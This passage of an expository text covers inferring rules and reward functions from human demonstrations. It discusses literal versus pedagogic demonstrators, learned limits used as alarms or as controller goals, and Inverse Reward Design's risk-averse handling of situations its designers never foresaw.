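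Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is worse to mistake an ordinary demonstration for a lesson or a lesson for an ordinary demonstration. In their example, a robot is allowed to walk on pavement and has to infer whether it may also walk on grass. If grass is allowed, a person who is just walking chooses grass or pavement with equal probability, while a person who is teaching always chooses grass. If the robot starts with even odds and then sees someone walk on the pavement, it should put the probability that grass is forbidden at two-thirds if it assumes the person was just walking, and at one if it assumes the person was teaching.

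They prove a ranking that holds for any task in which the person and the robot share the same payoff:

| | Person teaches | Person just does the task |
|---|---|---|
| Robot assumes teaching | Best | Worst |
| Robot assumes doing | Second | Third |

Each outcome is at least as good as the one ranked below it, and the proof has three steps. First, a robot that correctly assumes the human is teaching responds optimally to a teacher, so no other robot does better with that teacher. Second, when the robot assumes the human is just doing the task, a teacher by definition does at least as well as an ordinary demonstrator. Third, that same robot responds optimally to an ordinary demonstrator, so a robot that assumes teaching can't do better with that demonstrator.

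Milli and Dragan then reanalysed the tile data. As the theorem predicts, the robot that wrongly assumed teaching did significantly worse than the robot that wrongly assumed doing. But the robot that assumed teaching did slightly worse even when people were trying to teach, although that difference was not significant. Milli and Dragan suggest that people vary in how much they teach, which makes a robot that relies on teaching perform worse. Letting the robot estimate how much each person was teaching did not help. A model that predicts people's actions more accurately can still lead to worse conclusions about what they want.

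Users of a specification miner should ask demonstrators to teach the specification, but the miner should interpret the recordings as if the demonstrators were only performing the task. In particular, it should not readily infer that missing behaviour was left out on purpose.

A teacher also needs to know about the learner. *Adaptive Teaching of Temporal Logic Formulas to Learners with Preferences* (2020) presents a first attempt at choosing examples for a learner that prefers some temporal formulas to others. The preference matters even more when the teacher can show only acceptable traces. A tell-tale is enough for a learner that prefers tighter rules, but a learner that prefers shorter ones will keep the formula "true" whatever acceptable traces it sees, because every trace satisfies it.

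The table-top study by Cuellar and colleagues, in which inferred rules captured more of the intended patterns than participants' own descriptions did, also used deliberate teaching. Its participants knew that their arrangements were supposed to follow patterns, so the results may not extend to logs of people at work. The study also shows how vague ordinary language can be. Of the participants who described objects as "clustering" around a corner of the box, some always placed them against the walls, while others only placed them nearby.

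*Show or Tell?* (2020) used a teaching game and found that demonstrations were less likely than language to convey nuance, but that language suffered more when teacher and learner perceived things differently. A person who can both show an arrangement and describe it, for example as "touching the wall", avoids some of the problems of each.

### Using a rule as an alarm or as a goal

How much a wrong rule matters depends on what it is for. Suppose the true rule is that a turning car must get down to 9, and that the current drivers always brake to 8 or 9. An engineer could use a learned limit to monitor these drivers, or give it to a controller that minimises travel time:

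| Use | Too tight (α = 8) | Too loose (α = 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for the current drivers | False alarm whenever a car gets down only to 9 | No errors |
| Goal for the controller | Slightly slower than necessary, but always acceptable | Violation in every turn |

The loose rule makes no errors as an alarm because none of these drivers has a lowest speed between 9 and 12, the range where the rule is wrong. The controller looks for the fastest turn that the rule permits, so it slows to exactly 12 every time, which the rule wrongly permits.

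Tests on recordings from the current drivers can't reveal this problem, because the controller drives differently. Erring towards a tight rule is therefore safer for an optimizer, as long as the rule still permits some way of doing the task. In an alarm, a rule that is too tight causes false alarms, and people who get many of them may start to ignore the alarm or switch it off.

Wang and colleagues provide the more direct 2026 evidence on training with good examples alone. Their formulas stopped distinguishing the classes once the negative examples were removed. The SafeQIL agents also fell short of the violation-free human demonstrations they learned from, but there was no matching test with labelled violations, so the result doesn't show how much such labels would have helped.

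### Caution in situations the designer never considered

One way to limit the harm from optimizing a loosely specified goal is to treat the goal as evidence of what its designer wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to hand-written reward functions. In its example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her reward function works when she tests it on dirt and grass, but she never considers lava. The function therefore has no sensible value for lava, and a robot that later encounters it may drive straight in.

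The method assumes that a designer is likely to write a reward function if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment. More precisely, the probability that the designer writes a given reward function is proportional to e^(βV), where V is the true reward that a robot following it would be expected to earn in training, and β is how good the designer is at writing reward functions. The robot then infers the possible true reward functions from the written one.

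Since the training environment had no lava, a reward function that penalises lava would have led to the same behaviour there as one that ignores it. The written reward function therefore provides no evidence about lava, and the robot remains as uncertain about it as before. When planning under this uncertainty, the robot prefers plans that avoid bad outcomes.

Suppose each move costs 1, the direct route takes four moves and crosses one lava tile, and the way round takes eight moves. The robot considers it possible that lava costs nothing or that it costs 10:

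| Route | If lava costs nothing | If lava costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −4 | −14 |
| Way round | −8 | −8 |

A robot that takes the written reward function literally crosses the lava, because the function has no penalty for it, while a robot that compares the worst cases goes around.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider two sensor readings that always agree in training but later disagree, so that one indicates a tile is the target and the other indicates it is grass. A robot that takes its reward function literally follows whichever sensor that function uses. The cautious robot goes to a target on which both sensors agree. The researchers report that their approach did substantially better than taking the reward function literally. It avoided lava even in tests where the designer had not given the robot a separate signal for lava.

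The exact calculation is usually too slow, because the robot has to solve a planning problem for every reward function that the designer could have written. One shortcut is to work out how a robot with the written reward function would behave in training, and treat that behaviour as a set of β expert demonstrations. The written reward function is then evidence only about good behaviour in the training environment. Like violation-free recordings, it provides no evidence about situations that never arose.

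The method needs more background knowledge than a typical log provides. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes that certain things are known, including the set of reward functions the designer was choosing from and how the robot plans. The robot also needs a model of the training environment. For a mined specification, the equivalent would be a record of the conditions the recordings covered.

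Someone also has to define caution. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several options, including maximising the worst-case reward for each state or for each whole path. Assuming the worst separately for each state is at least as cautious, because it can combine penalties from different reward functions, even if no single reward function includes them all. The robot's caution also depends on the range of penalties it considers. In the lava example, if the way round took 20 moves, the robot would cross the lava even when planning for the worst case, because it never considered a penalty above 10.

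The main drawback of this caution is that the robot also avoids harmless novelties. If the red tile turns out to be new paving, the robot has wasted four moves. Similarly, a car that learned its turning rule on dry roads could treat wet turns as unknown, neither permitted nor forbidden. Its controller could then avoid wet turns where possible, and its monitor could refer them to a person. That works on a mostly dry route, but in a rainy week the controller may find no route that avoids them, and the monitor may refer every turn to the person.
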